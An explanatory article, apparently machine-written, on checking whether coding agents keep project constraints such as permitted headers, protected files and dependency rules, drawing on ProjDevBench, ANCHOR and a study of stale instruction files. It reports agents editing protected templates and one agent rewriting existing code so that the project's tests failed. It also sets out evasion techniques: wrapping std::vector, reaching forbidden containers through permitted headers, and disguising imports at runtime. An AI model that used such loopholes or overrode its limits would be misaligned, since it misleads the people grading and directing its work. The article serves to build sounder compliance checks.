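# Testing whether coding agents follow project constraints: allowed libraries, protected files and restricted language features

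## What project constraints are and why functional tests miss them

A project constraint is an explicit rule about how to do or deliver programming work, separate from what the finished program must compute. Examples are "use only these libraries" and "leave these files alone". Programmers have long worked under such rules, and people now give them to coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so it works inside a scaffold, which is software such as Claude Code or Codex CLI that supplies the model with tools, instructions and memory.

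A run is a loop in which the model requests an action, such as opening a file or compiling the program, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next action. The full record of what the agent said and did is its trajectory. Trajectories can be very long. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 138 turns and 4.81 million tokens (word fragments) per task. The diff is the set of differences between the project folder the agent received and the folder at the end of the run.

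Coding benchmarks mostly rely on functional tests, which typically run the program on some input, compare its output with the expected output, and sometimes limit time and memory. These tests don't determine whether the agent obeyed a project constraint. That requires a compliance check, a procedure that decides whether the agent kept one particular rule.

### The STLite Vector task

The ProjDevBench task "STLite Vector" shows the gap. The agent has to write its own C++ vector, an array that grows as the program adds elements, in a file called `vector.hpp`. Every C++ compiler already comes with one, `std::vector`, which a program gets by including the header `<vector>`. But the agent may include only five standard headers (`cstdio`, `cstring`, `iostream`, `cmath` and `string`), and it must leave two supplied helper files, `exceptions.hpp` and `utility.hpp`, unchanged. Human solutions average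 about 130 lines.

Now suppose an agent submits this instead:

```cpp
#include <vector>

template <typename T>
class vector {
    std::vector<T> inner;
public:
    void push_back(const T &value) { inner.push_back(value); }
    std::size_t size() const { return inner.size(); }
    // the same for every other operation
};
```

The wrapper class has the right name and operations, and it passes each operation to a standard vector hidden inside. If the task requires its own error types, the agent adds a line that checks the index first and throws the right error. Elements come out in the right order, the standard vector frees the memory, and the code runs fast because compiler engineers have spent decades optimizing that vector. Functional tests check only inputs, outputs and resource use, and on these the wrapper does at least as well as a solution that follows the constraint.

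Compilation does not appear to stop the wrapper either. The *关于* ("About") page of ACMClassOJ, the online judge that compiles and tests submissions for ProjDevBench, gives the command for C++ submissions, which is an ordinary g++ call with no option that would block a header. The wrapper's success is still an inference and not a recorded result, because the command does not show what the hidden test programs contain. A test could catch the wrapper by accident. The C++ standard gives `std::vector<bool>` a special packed form whose elements do not behave like ordinary variables, so a careless wrapper might fail to compile when a test stores true/false values. That failure would only reveal a difference in behaviour, which an agent could fix while still using the forbidden header.

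Teachers met this problem before benchmark builders did. NUILab's *CT 301 Homework 2* asks students to write their own vector, and the sample test compares the student's class with `std::vector`. A class that simply wrapped `std::vector` would do well, because the test would be comparing the standard vector with itself. The grading scheme therefore deducts up to 20 points out of 100 for `std::vector` or smart pointers (library objects that manage memory automatically) anywhere in the source. A University of Pennsylvania assignment has students build a simplified vector with three permitted headers. Its instructors say that writing the structure oneself gives experience with C++ and that the vector is a fundamental data structure. The program's output cannot show whether the student learned what the exercise was meant to teach.

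### When breaking a rule changes nothing the tests can see

Functional tests can catch a violation of a rule about method when it pushes a measured quantity, such as memory use, over a limit. ProjDevBench's "File Storage" task has a memory limit of 6 MiB, which pushes the agent towards keeping its data on disk. Lu and colleagues report that a submission failed because it built its index in memory and used 8.2 MiB. The "Bookstore" task has a similar rule against keeping the main data permanently in memory, but its limit is 64 MiB. A program that breaks this rule may still stay well under the limit, depending on how much data the tests load, so the benchmark has a language model read the code and decide whether it complies.

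*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of Python tasks with extra requirements, provides a second example. A developer wants a web service that registers users, rejects passwords shorter than 12 characters, and stores passwords only as hashes (scrambled forms from which nobody can easily recover the original). The model's code runs but meets neither password requirement. A functional test could find the first fault by sending an 11-character password and checking whether the service accepts it. A test that only sends requests and reads replies cannot find the second, because the service replies in the same way whether it stores a hash or the plain password.

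The example also shows that people use the word "constraint" for different things. Gunnu and colleagues count any explicit developer requirement about how code should be written or how it should behave. Their categories include rules such as "round the final output to 2 decimal places", which an ordinary test can check well because the rule is part of what the program must compute. The narrower definition of a project constraint excludes such rules. This matters when comparing figures, because a high score under the broad definition may come largely from requirements that tests would have covered anyway.

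### Four places where the evidence lies

If the program's behaviour does not show whether the agent followed a rule, testers need other evidence, and the kind of check that can work depends on where that evidence is.

A violation is often visible in the source code. The wrapper above, for example, needs the line `#include <vector>`. A static check, which reads the source without running it, is the natural tool for rules about permitted headers, forbidden containers and banned language features.

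Other rules concern which files the agent changes. A checker can't tell from `vector.hpp` whether the agent also edited the helper file `exceptions.hpp`, so it compares the submitted helper file with the original or looks for it in the diff. The same evidence shows whether a required file exists and whether the agent left temporary build files in the repository (the project folder together with its recorded history).

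Several ProjDevBench tasks require the build to produce an executable named `code`. A checker can read the build instructions in a configuration file, but running the build and looking for the executable gives the clearest evidence.

Some rules can be checked only from the agent's trajectory. If an agent edits a protected helper file while debugging and restores it before finishing, the final diff shows no change to that file. The agent has followed a rule that the file must be unchanged at the end, but broken a rule that it must never edit the file. ProjDevBench also limits how many times an agent can submit to the online judge, with a fixed limit of 2 to 18 submissions for each task. The finished code doesn't show how many submissions the agent made. Its README describes a script that collects the submission records from the run's logs and leaves out any beyond the limit.

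### From single answers to whole repositories

Checking explicit instructions one by one became a common way to test language models with IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google published in 2023. Its prompts asked for ordinary prose under conditions that a short program could verify, such as a minimum number of words. Later benchmarks applied the idea to code. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with an average of about 13 constraints each, drawn from 50 types that allow a yes-or-no verdict, which GPT-4 gave. CIFE followed in December 2025 with 1,000 Python tasks and about seven constraints per task. The strong models it tested satisfied over 90% of the constraints on average, but satisfied every constraint in only 39 to 66% of tasks. One of CodeIF's eight categories covers files and external libraries, but in both benchmarks the model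 only returns a single text answer, so it cannot damage a supplied file or clutter a repository as an agent can. Benchmarks that put models to work in repositories, of which SWE-bench is the best known, at first scored them by tests alone. When Lu and colleagues compared ProjDevBench with ten other coding benchmarks, only ProjDevBench and E2EDevBench also reviewed whether the code follows the specification.

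### ProjDevBench's tasks and checks

Lu and colleagues published ProjDevBench in February 2026. They started with about 2,800 problems from an online judge for undergraduate computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (ACMOJ, according to the ProjDevBench README). About 100 of these required project-level work, with several files, a build configuration or a program that keeps state across many commands. The researchers chose 20 of those that were difficult and had clear specifications and thorough tests, and discarded problems whose tests had known gaps. They kept STLite Vector and checked the header rule separately.

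The tasks come from coursework, which probably explains why so many of the rules forbid ready-made components. *DataStructure Awesome*, a page by the student xiyuanyang-code about a Shanghai Jiao Tong data structures course, lists the vector and four other containers as final assignments, and all five are tasks in the benchmark. The remaining tasks include interpreters for small programming languages, a train ticket system and a codec for an image format. Nearly all are in C++. Ten tasks take a whole Git repository as the submission, nine take C++ source directly, and one takes programs in a minimal assembly language.

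Fifteen tasks start from a partial codebase and five from only the specification. An agent can break a protected-file rule only if the task supplies a protected file, and all eight of the benchmark's protected-file rules are in the tasks that start from a codebase.

During a run, the agent works in an isolated container with its own Git repository. The prompt tells it to read the task's README, write the solution, commit and push its changes, and submit to the online judge. The judge returns verdicts such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and the agent may revise and try again. The code review, which accounts for a fifth of the final score, comes only after the agent has finished. The agent therefore gets repeated feedback on whether its code works, but none on whether it follows the rules. If it breaks a header rule, it can find out only by checking its code against the wording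 of the task.

For the review, Lu and colleagues provide a registry of eight check functions, and each task has its own list of rules that call them. There are 56 rules in all.

| Check function | What it verifies | Rules using it |
|---|---|---|
| `ensure_allowed_includes` | The code includes only permitted standard headers | 5 |
| `forbid_pattern_in_files` | Named files do not contain a given pattern | 0 |
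| `forbid_pattern_recursive` | Nothing in the repository matches a given pattern | 9 |
| `ensure_files_unchanged` | Supplied files match the originals | 8 |
| `ensure_files_exist` | Required files are present | 1 |
| `ensure_gitignore_contains` | The list of files for Git to ignore has the required entries | 2 |
| `ensure_cmake_outputs_code` | The build configuration produces an executable named `code` | 6 |
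| `llm_as_a_judge` | A language model assesses code quality or compliance | 25 |

STLite Vector uses three of these: one rule for the headers, one for the helper files, and one that has a language model rate the readability of `vector.hpp`. Every task has a readability rule like the last one, and these rules make up 20 of the 25 in the bottom row. Readability is a matter of degree, so it isn't a project constraint in the sense used here. An agent either keeps or breaks each of the benchmark's other 36 rules. Ordinary programs check 31 of them, and a language model judges the other five, including the Bookstore rule about data in memory. The benchmark's logs preserve the trajectory, but none of the eight functions is described as reading it.

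## Stating a restriction so that it can be judged

A compliance check can't be more exact than the rule it tests. If two careful programmers read a rule and disagree about whether a program follows it, the verdict depends on an interpretation that the agent never saw. Test writers can avoid most of these disagreements by deciding, before they write any check, which items the rule lists, which files it covers, which exceptions apply, where the agent will read it, and whether the agent can follow it along with all the other rules.

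### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist contains the only permitted items, while a denylist contains prohibited items and everything else is permitted. The STLite Vector task has an allowlist of five headers, and ProjDevBench's big-integer task has a denylist with one entry, the line `using namespace std;`.

An allowlist forbids anything its author forgot to include, even if it is harmless. The STLite Vector list omits `<cstddef>`, a small header that defines the standard type for sizes, so an agent that includes it out of habit breaks the rule. The same habit is fine in the benchmark's priority queue task, where the permitted headers are `<cstddef>` and `<functional>`. A denylist instead permits anything its author forgot. If a rule written in 2020 banned every standard container by name, an agent could still use `std::flat_map`, which C++23 added, without breaking the letter of the rule.

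Allowlists suit tasks that need few libraries or language features, such as writing one data structure. A denylist is the only practical form when the permitted set is too large to write out. For example, a rule against `using namespace std;` has to be a denylist, because nobody could list every other statement a program may contain.

A rule's wording doesn't always show whether it is an allowlist or a denylist. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that attaches engineering rules to tasks in real repositories, gives the example "Do not add any new third-party dependency". This is worded like a denylist but works as an allowlist of the project's existing dependencies. Another example prohibits introducing pandas, a Python library for tabular data, for a simple transformation. This is a true denylist, and an agent could obey it by installing a rival library instead.

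Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether to list headers, types or both. A list of headers restricts the `#include` lines but not the types that the code uses. One standard header can include another, so a program may be able to use `std::vector` without including `<vector>` directly. A rule meant to keep `std::vector` out of the program should name the type as well.

### Which files the rule covers

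ProjDevBench states some file rules by naming the files the agent may edit and others by naming the files it may not. In the image codec task, the agent may edit only `qoi.h`, and all other files must match the template. In the Minesweeper task, it must not modify `basic.cpp` or `advanced.cpp`.

Suppose an agent working on the codec adds a file called `test_qoi.cpp`. One reviewer would pass it because creating a file isn't editing one, while another would fail it because the agent has now put its own code in two files. The requirement to match the template doesn't help, since the template has no counterpart to the new file. In the Minesweeper task, a new file is clearly allowed, but the wording also lets the agent change everything around the two protected files. If the project has a build configuration, the agent could change it to compile a different file instead of `basic.cpp`. The task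 writer can settle the codec case by writing "Change only `qoi.h`, and do not create, delete or rename any other file" and stating whether temporary build files count.

Rules about the content of code need a scope too. The obvious way to test a homemade vector is to compare it with `std::vector`, as the NUILab homework does. An agent that commits such a test has broken a ban on `std::vector` if the ban covers the whole repository, but has done good work if the ban covers only the file it submits. ProjDevBench's function for finding forbidden patterns can search only certain file types and ignore comments, so whoever sets up a check already has to choose its scope, and the agent needs to know that scope as well.

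### Exceptions

Many C++ restrictions concern the STL, or Standard Template Library, a common name for the containers and algorithms that come with the language. People disagree about what it includes, so "no STL" on its own would tell an agent very little. East Carolina University's *Answer to Question 01A-6* bans the STL for a programming course but exempts the `min` and `max` functions from `<algorithm>`. Students can recognize a banned type by the angle brackets in its name, as in `vector<t>`. The page bans `string` separately because its name has no brackets. ProjDevBench's train ticket task permits `std::string` but bans the whole `<algorithm>` header.

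The angle-bracket test is quick to apply, but read literally it also bans a student's own template, such as `MyVector<int>`. Exceptions can depend on the stage of a project. In Kent State University's *CS 23001 Computer Science II* (2025), students build their own string type and may not use the standard string or other libraries unless a milestone says so. The third and fourth milestones allow `std::vector`, so anyone checking that rule has to know which milestone the code belongs to.

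### Rewriting the rule for the train ticket system

Task 017 in ProjDevBench, a train ticket system, is one of the benchmark's largest, with human solutions averaging about 4,200 lines in 20 files. Lu and colleagues summarise its restriction in their table of review rules as "No STL containers (except std::string)" and no `<algorithm>`. The task text may be more detailed, but people often write such rules in about this form, which leaves it unclear whether a good deal of ordinary code is allowed. The last column of the table below gives the verdict under a rewritten version of the rule, which follows the table.

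| Code in the repository | Why the short rule leaves it open | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| `std::array` | The C++ standard classes it as a container, but it has a fixed size and behaves much like a built-in array | Violation |
| `std::pair` | It holds just two values, and the standard does not class it as a container | Allowed |
| `std::unique_ptr`, `std::shared_ptr` | These smart pointers manage memory, which is part of a container's job, but they are not containers | Allowed |
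| `std::priority_queue` | The standard calls it a container adaptor, a wrapper around another container | Violation |
| `std::min` without `#include <algorithm>` | The function belongs to the banned header, but other headers often make it available | Violation |
| `#include <bits/stdc++.h>` | This GCC header brings in the whole library, `<algorithm>` included, under another name | Violation |
| `std::map` in a test file | The short rule does not say whether tests count | Violation |

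The doubt about `std::pair` is understandable. Kao's *Important Notes for Programming Exams* lists `pair`, `vector` and `array` together as basic STL data containers. A reviewer who learned C++ from such notes would fail a program that a reader of the standard would pass.

A version that settles these cases might read:

```text
These rules cover every C++ file in the final commit, whatever its
extension, including tests. They do not cover comments.

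1. Include only your own headers and these standard ones: <cstddef>,
   <cstdint>, <cstdio>, <cstring>, <fstream>, <iostream>, <memory>,
   <stdexcept>, <string>, <utility>.
2. Do not use any type from the containers chapter of the C++20
   standard, even if a permitted header makes it available. This rules
   out std::array, std::vector, std::map and std::priority_queue.
3. You may use std::pair, std::unique_ptr and std::shared_ptr. You may
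   use std::string, including for binary data.
4. Do not call any function that the standard declares in <algorithm>,
   including std::sort, std::min and std::max. You may call std::swap,
   which belongs to <utility>.
```

Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. An author who doesn't mind `std::array` can move it to the third rule, and reviewers will still agree with one another.

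The phrase about binary data is a concession. A string can hold arbitrary bytes, so an agent could pack its records into one and use it as a growing array, which is much of what the ban on `std::vector` was presumably meant to prevent. "Use `std::string` only for text" would forbid that, but reviewers would then argue over whether a record with a name, a date and a price is text. Whoever writes the restriction has to either accept an obvious loophole or use a rule that needs human judgement.

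Two people can test the wording by separately applying it to a dozen short programs, including the awkward ones in the table. Wherever their verdicts differ, the wording needs another sentence. This takes about an hour and is better done before the agents run, because changing a rule afterwards means running them again.

### Where the agent reads the rule

A precise rule can still fail if another instruction contradicts it. In ProjDevBench, the agent receives a general prompt that varies between tasks only in details such as the problem number, and the README gives the requirements of the specific task. One of the reminders at the end of the general prompt is "Full control over workspace including file modifications", but eight of the 20 tasks protect supplied files.

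The prompt also sends the agent to the README, and Lu and colleagues call the restrictions on templates "explicit", so agents appear to get a warning. Most human readers would treat the reminder as a general permission and the README as an exception. But an agent could also take the reminder as permission to edit `exceptions.hpp` to get its code to compile.

This contradiction weakens any conclusion from such an edit. Lu and colleagues report that agents sometimes modified protected templates, and they see this as part of a pattern of agents treating specification requirements as secondary to working code. That may be right, but some of those agents may have simply believed the prompt, and the reported results can't separate the two explanations. The prompt's section on scoring doesn't help either, because it covers test points and the submission limit but not the code review. The sentence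 "You may change any file except those that the README protects" would have removed the contradiction.

### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Outside benchmarks, people often put standing rules in an instruction file, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and Codex CLI reads `AGENTS.md`. These files go out of date. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

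Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured what agents do when the instruction file conflicts with the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently used one convention, such as `logging` for status messages, and the instruction file specified another, such as `print`. Xu and Wu tested each of the 16 kinds of convention in both directions, so that a model's general tendency to use `logging` could not bias the result. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

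In the first condition, the agents got only the project and the request, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the mismatch in its report in 79 of its 80 runs, but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the mismatch. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

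In the second condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, which applies to all of the user's projects. They told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and existing code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI no longer rewrote anything, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

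Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The scaffold delivers the instruction file in a user message, which the model treats as an instruction. The code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page or file can't take control of them. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the experiment changed what the agents were told about precedence and never changed the channel, for example by delivering the same convention through a tool.

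If the explanation is right, the rule protecting a file in ProjDevBench would also carry less authority than the prompt's grant of full control, because the agent has to open the README with a tool to see the rule. The prompt directs the agent to the README, however, which may make up for this.

Following the file was also not obviously a mistake. A team that has just decided to move from `print` to `logging` will have an instruction file that specifies `logging` and a lot of old code that uses `print`. To the agent this looks the same as a stale file, but the file is right. The added sentence would then do harm. If `AGENTS.md` prohibits a library that older modules still use, an agent that follows the code will break the prohibition. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which they had defined the file as the outdated source.

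They do distinguish rules for the agent, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code, such as "We use print for progress messages", which the agent can check by reading the code. An author who means a rule should phrase it as one and say what to do about code that already breaks it: "Do not use `print` in new code. Leave existing calls as they are." The Codex CLI rewrites broke the project's tests, but a compliance check for the convention in the instruction file would have passed them. Adding the second sentence would have made them clear violations.

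### How ANCHOR generates its rules

Writing rules by hand is feasible for 20 tasks. ANCHOR has 358 tasks from 23 repositories, with 2,836 constraints, or about eight per task. Zhu and colleagues generated the constraints with language models and had people check a sample.

They collected task instructions, review comments and feedback on trajectories to find out what developers ask of coding agents. They then labelled the requirements in this material, and senior engineers merged and sorted the labels into ten categories, divided into 78 narrower types.

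| Category | Types | Constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 8 | 371 | Do not run `git commit` with `--no-verify` |
| Workflow | 9 | 512 | Reproduce the bug before attempting a fix |
| Scope of changes | 7 | 518 | Modify at most three files |
| Code style | 13 | 223 | Use `snake_case` for Python variables |
| Implementation | 13 | 283 | Use `httpx` rather than `requests` |
| Environment | 6 | 70 | Do not write files outside the workspace |
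| Dependencies and build | 5 | 49 | Do not modify `poetry.lock` |
| Security | 6 | 49 | Do not use `sudo` |
| Testing | 6 | 530 | Add a regression test that reproduces the bug |
| Reporting | 5 | 231 | Cite the modified file path and line numbers |

Restrictions on libraries, files and language features make up about one in thirteen of ANCHOR's constraints. There are 64 constraints on required libraries, forbidden libraries and new dependencies, 105 on particular files and directories, and 44 on language features and syntax. An overall ANCHOR score therefore mostly reflects other kinds of rule.

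Each task begins with a real GitHub issue and the patch that fixed it. The pipeline first summarizes the repository's documentation. A model then picks the types of constraint that might suit the task and turns some of them into concrete rules. The pipeline groups related rules, and a model writes the result up as a developer's request, keeping exact file paths and command names.

To be accepted, a constraint has to meet five criteria:

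- A senior engineer might plausibly say it when assigning the task.
- It does not stop the agent from completing the task.
- It is specific enough for an objective verdict. "Write clean code" fails, while requiring a comment on every new helper method passes.
- It refers to details of this task, such as its files or tools.
- It does not give away the reference patch. If the patch touches two files, "at most 5 files" is acceptable and "exactly 2 files" is not.

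The prompt also tells the model to avoid rules that would fit any coding task, rules that any reasonable attempt would satisfy, and rules that restate the problem. But stricter rules can reveal the fix. In 213 of the 358 tasks the reference patch touches at most two files, so a limit of five would rarely restrict an agent that makes a normal fix. A tighter limit would test more but reveal more about the patch. Similarly, telling an agent to stay inside `common/crypto/` reveals where the bug is. The model has access to the reference patch while it writes the constraints, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints may contain hints.

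Five engineers with 6 to 12 years of experience independently audited the constraints in 50 tasks. They judged 94% of the constraints feasible, 94% consistent with the repository and 96% realistic. A constraint was infeasible if, for example, it confined edits to a directory that did not contain the relevant files. It was inconsistent if it mentioned a file or tool that the repository did not have. The engineers agreed on 92% to 98% of the labels, depending on the question.

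Those are good figures for single rules, but errors add up across a task. If each task has eight constraints, and each constraint has a 6% chance of being infeasible, about 39% of tasks would contain at least one that the agent could not keep. This assumes that the errors are independent. They probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the true share, but it could still be large enough to matter for any score that requires an agent to keep every rule in a task.

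### Whether the agent can keep all the rules at once

Rules that are feasible one at a time can be impossible to follow together. For example, a task might include the rules "modify at most two files", "add a regression test in a new file" and "update the README". Any engineer would accept each rule alone, but the fix, the test and the README make three files. The five engineers judged each constraint separately, so the audit would not have caught this conflict.

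ANCHOR does include some conflicts on purpose, and handles them by stating which rule wins. Its grouped constraints have three kinds of link. AND means that the agent must keep both rules, and THEN means that it must keep both in the given order. PRIORITY joins two rules that conflict, and the agent passes if it keeps the more important one, whatever happens to the other. A request might say, for instance, that the change should stay under 50 lines but that keeping the public interface intact matters more. Reviewers can judge that, because the text tells them what to do when both are impossible. (The less important rule still counts as broken in the benchmark's strictest score.)

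Accidental conflicts are harder to find. Zhu and colleagues point out that checking whether agents complete fewer tasks once the rules are added doesn't reveal these conflicts, because an agent can fix the bug while ignoring a rule it could not have kept.

The dependable method is to produce one solution per task that passes the tests and follows every rule. ANCHOR's reference patches may not do this, because developers wrote them for the original issues, before the constraints existed. For rules about workflow and reporting, a patch would not be enough, so someone would have to carry out the whole task under the full set of rules and record the steps.

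## Checking headers, libraries and dependencies

A program normally has to name a library before it can use it, so rules about libraries are among the easiest to check. The name appears in an `#include` line in C++ and in an import in Python or JavaScript. A checker can collect these names and report any that the rule does not permit. It can still report violations that the agent did not commit (false positives) or miss real ones (false negatives).

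### Collecting the headers

Lu and colleagues apply header allowlists to the five ProjDevBench tasks in which agents write their own containers. The list, linked hash map and map tasks permit the same five headers as STLite Vector, while the priority queue task permits only `cstddef` and `functional`, which come from its template.

A check for the priority queue task can work like this:

1. Open the submitted file, `priority_queue.hpp`, and remove the comments.
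2. Collect the name in every `#include` line.
3. If the name belongs to another file in the submission, repeat the first two steps on that file, unless the task supplied it.
4. Compare every remaining name with the allowlist.

In Python, this takes about 25 lines:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("submission").resolve()
ALLOWED = {"cstddef", "functional"}
SUPPLIED = {ROOT / "exceptions.hpp", ROOT / "utility.hpp"}

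TOKEN = re.compile(r'"(?:\\.|[^"\\\n])*"|//[^\n]*|/\*.*?\*/', re.S)
INCLUDE = re.compile(r'^[ \t]*#[ \t]*include[ \t]*([<"])([^>"\n]+)', re.M)

def strip_comments(text):
    return TOKEN.sub(lambda m: m[0] if m[0][0] == '"' else " ", text)

def violations(file, seen):
    seen.add(file)
    found = []
    for mark, name in INCLUDE.findall(strip_comments(file.read_text())):
        target = (file.parent / name).resolve()
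        if mark == '"' and target.is_file():
            if target not in SUPPLIED | seen:
                found += violations(target, seen)
        elif name not in ALLOWED:
            found.append((file.name, name))
    return found

print(violations(ROOT / "priority_queue.hpp", set()))
```

The other four tasks use the same program with a different allowlist and submitted file name. The program skips the supplied helper files because they may include headers that the agent did not choose. If the agent adds `#include <vector>` to a helper file, the separate check for unchanged files has to catch it.

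The table compares this program with a plain text search for `#include <` in `priority_queue.hpp` alone.

| What the agent wrote | Plain search | Program above |
|---|---|---|
| `// #include <vector>` | False positive | Correctly ignored |
| `# include <vector>` | Missed | Reported |
| `#include "vector"` | Missed | Reported |
| `#include "helper.hpp"`, where that file includes `<vector>` | Missed | Reported |
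| `#define BOX <vector>`, then `#include BOX` | Missed | Missed |
| `#include <stddef.h>` | Reported | Reported |
| `#include <vector>` between `#ifdef LOCAL_TEST` and `#endif` | Reported | Reported |

The third row is easy to overlook because programmers use quotation marks for their own files and angle brackets for library headers. But when a compiler finds no local file for a quoted name such as `vector`, it searches the library directories, so the checker has to look for the file instead of relying on the punctuation.

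Whether the last two reports are correct depends on the wording of the rule. `<stddef.h>` is the older C name for `<cstddef>`, so a reviewer might accept it. The judge would compile the code in the last row only if it defined `LOCAL_TEST`, so that report is correct only if the rule also covers test code.

Real projects run similar checks. The encrypted messaging library toxcore has a script, *check_includes*, that compares the name between the angle brackets of an `#include` line with an allowlist. It checks only `.h` files, skips two directories, and lets one compatibility header include four extra system headers.

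A checker can also use the compiler's preprocessor, the stage that carries out `#include` lines. clang-tidy, the code checker of the LLVM compiler project, has a ready-made allowlist check, declared in LLVM's *RestrictSystemIncludesCheck.h*. An older copy of the code behind it shows that LLVM separates system headers from local ones by how the compiler classified the file it found. This method works despite the `BOX` trick. But a preprocessor skips code that is switched off, so the check would miss the `LOCAL_TEST` row and a forbidden header that only the judge's settings switch on.

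In scoring agents, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative, because it blames the agent for a violation it did not commit. Mozilla's *Includes*, which describes a text-based checker for unused headers, also accepts some false negatives in order to have no false positives.

### Containers that come in through a permitted header

Even a complete list of the agent's `#include` lines can miss a forbidden container, because *Library introduction*, from the C++ standards committee WG21, allows one library header to include another. Library implementers mostly decide which headers each one includes, so the included headers can differ between compilers and between versions of one compiler.

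The priority queue task is affected because GCC's 2026 source for one of its two permitted headers, *include/functional*, includes `<unordered_map>`, `<vector>` and `<array>` when compiled in C++17 mode or later. The likely reason is that C++17 added text-searching tools to this header, and they store their tables in containers. LLVM's code for one of these tools, *boyer_moore_searcher.h*, includes the same three headers.

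ProjDevBench agents work in a container with version 13 of the GNU C++ compiler. That version uses C++17 by default, according to Red Hat's *New C features in GCC 13* (2023), so a file that includes only `<functional>` can use `std::vector` there without any change to the compiler settings. This also works in newer compilers. GCC 16.1 made C++20 the default, according to Biener's *GCC 16.1 Released* (2026), and the same includes apply in that mode.

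The older library has a second leak, which matters more for this task. A priority queue usually keeps its elements in a heap, an array ordered so that the largest element is always first. The C++ library functions that maintain such a heap officially belong to `<algorithm>`. But in C++17 mode, an older copy of GCC's *include/functional* also includes the internal file `bits/stl_algo.h`, and GCC's *bits/stl_algo.h* (2025) includes the heap functions. François Dumont proposed including a smaller file instead in GCC's *[PATCH] Move std::search into algobase.h*, a mailing-list thread from the end of May 2023. GCC 13.1 had come out in April, so version 13 very probably still has the larger include. The copy installed with GCC 14.3 has the smaller one.

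With GCC 13, then, an agent could probably write the core of its priority queue like this:

```cpp
#include <cstddef>
#include <functional>

template <typename T, class Compare = std::less<T>>
class priority_queue {
    std::vector<T> heap;
    Compare cmp;
public:
    void push(const T &value) {
        heap.push_back(value);
        std::push_heap(heap.begin(), heap.end(), cmp);
    }
    void pop() {
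        std::pop_heap(heap.begin(), heap.end(), cmp);
        heap.pop_back();
    }
    const T &top() const { return heap.front(); }
};
```

The header check passes this file because both names are on the allowlist. The library implements nearly everything the exercise presumably meant the programmer to implement. This example is an inference from the library source, and no agent is known to have submitted it. It assumes that the online judge uses a similar compiler and that the task doesn't require something this design does badly, such as merging two large queues quickly.

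The check is correct here, because the rule restricts headers, not types. So following the header rule in the priority queue task is weak evidence that the agent built its own data structure.

GCC can list every header it opens while building a program, but checking that list for `vector` would fail all submissions that include `<functional>`, even those that follow the rules, because `<functional>` is permitted and itself includes `vector`. Compiling in C++14 mode, where `<functional>` doesn't include the containers, would prevent submissions from getting them that way. It would also reject correct programs that use newer language features, so the task instructions would have to specify the dialect.

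The better fix is to also ban `std::vector` and the heap functions by name, and to check the code for those names. Task writers can test whether this is necessary by compiling a short program that includes only the permitted headers and declares one object of each type they want to exclude. If `std::vector<int> v;` compiles, the header list alone does not keep vectors out. They should use the judge's exact compiler and settings, because the result can change between versions, as it does for the heap functions.

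### Imports, manifests and lock files

Most libraries outside the C++ standard library are packages that a tool such as pip or npm downloads. A source check for Python collects lines such as `import requests` and `from requests import get`, then classifies each imported name by its origin. A name is local if the project contains a module with that name, and standard if it appears in Python's list of its own modules, `sys.stdlib_module_names`. The remaining names come from packages.

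A package's import name can differ from its package name. In Python, `import yaml` uses the package PyYAML, and `import PIL` uses Pillow. A check that searches the source for "Pillow" will miss `import PIL`, so the denylist needs both names.

A test can also check dependencies outside the source code. A project declares the packages it needs in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json`. A lock file, which the package tool usually writes, records the exact version of each package, including packages that other packages need. For a rule such as ANCHOR's "Do not add any new third-party dependency", the natural check is to compare the submitted manifest with the supplied one.

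A dependency check needs to cover both the source and the manifest. If a project already depends on `requests`, which also installs `urllib3`, an agent can write `import urllib3` without touching the manifest, and the code will run. A check of the manifest alone would miss that the code now relies directly on an undeclared package. An agent may also add a package to the manifest while trying out an idea and then leave it there. The source contains no import of that package, but the next person to install the project will still download it.

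Lock files produce more false positives. If an agent reruns the package tool for a good reason, the tool may update dozens of entries for indirect dependencies. A lock file can also name packages that the project doesn't use. A checker can use the lock file to trace where an unfamiliar package came from, but a new name there should not count as a violation by itself.

Some violations appear in none of these places. An agent can copy a library's source into the project, which turns an external import into a local one. It can build the module name at runtime, with `importlib.import_module("req" + "uests")`, or start a command-line program such as `curl` instead of importing a web library. Large new files that the task doesn't explain are a sign of copying, and most small projects have few enough calls to `importlib` or `subprocess` that someone can read each one.

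### Checking that the agent used a required library

Some rules require a library instead of forbidding one. The checker then has to find evidence that the program uses the library. An import alone is weak evidence, because a program can import a library and still do its work without it.

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, ran into this problem when they asked agents to build the server for a blogging site. All 80 of their build-from-scratch tasks describe the same server behavior, but the prompts add different rules about the server's structure. The researchers wrote three verifiers that search the added lines of the diff for patterns without running the code. Those lines contain everything the agent wrote, since these tasks start from an empty project.

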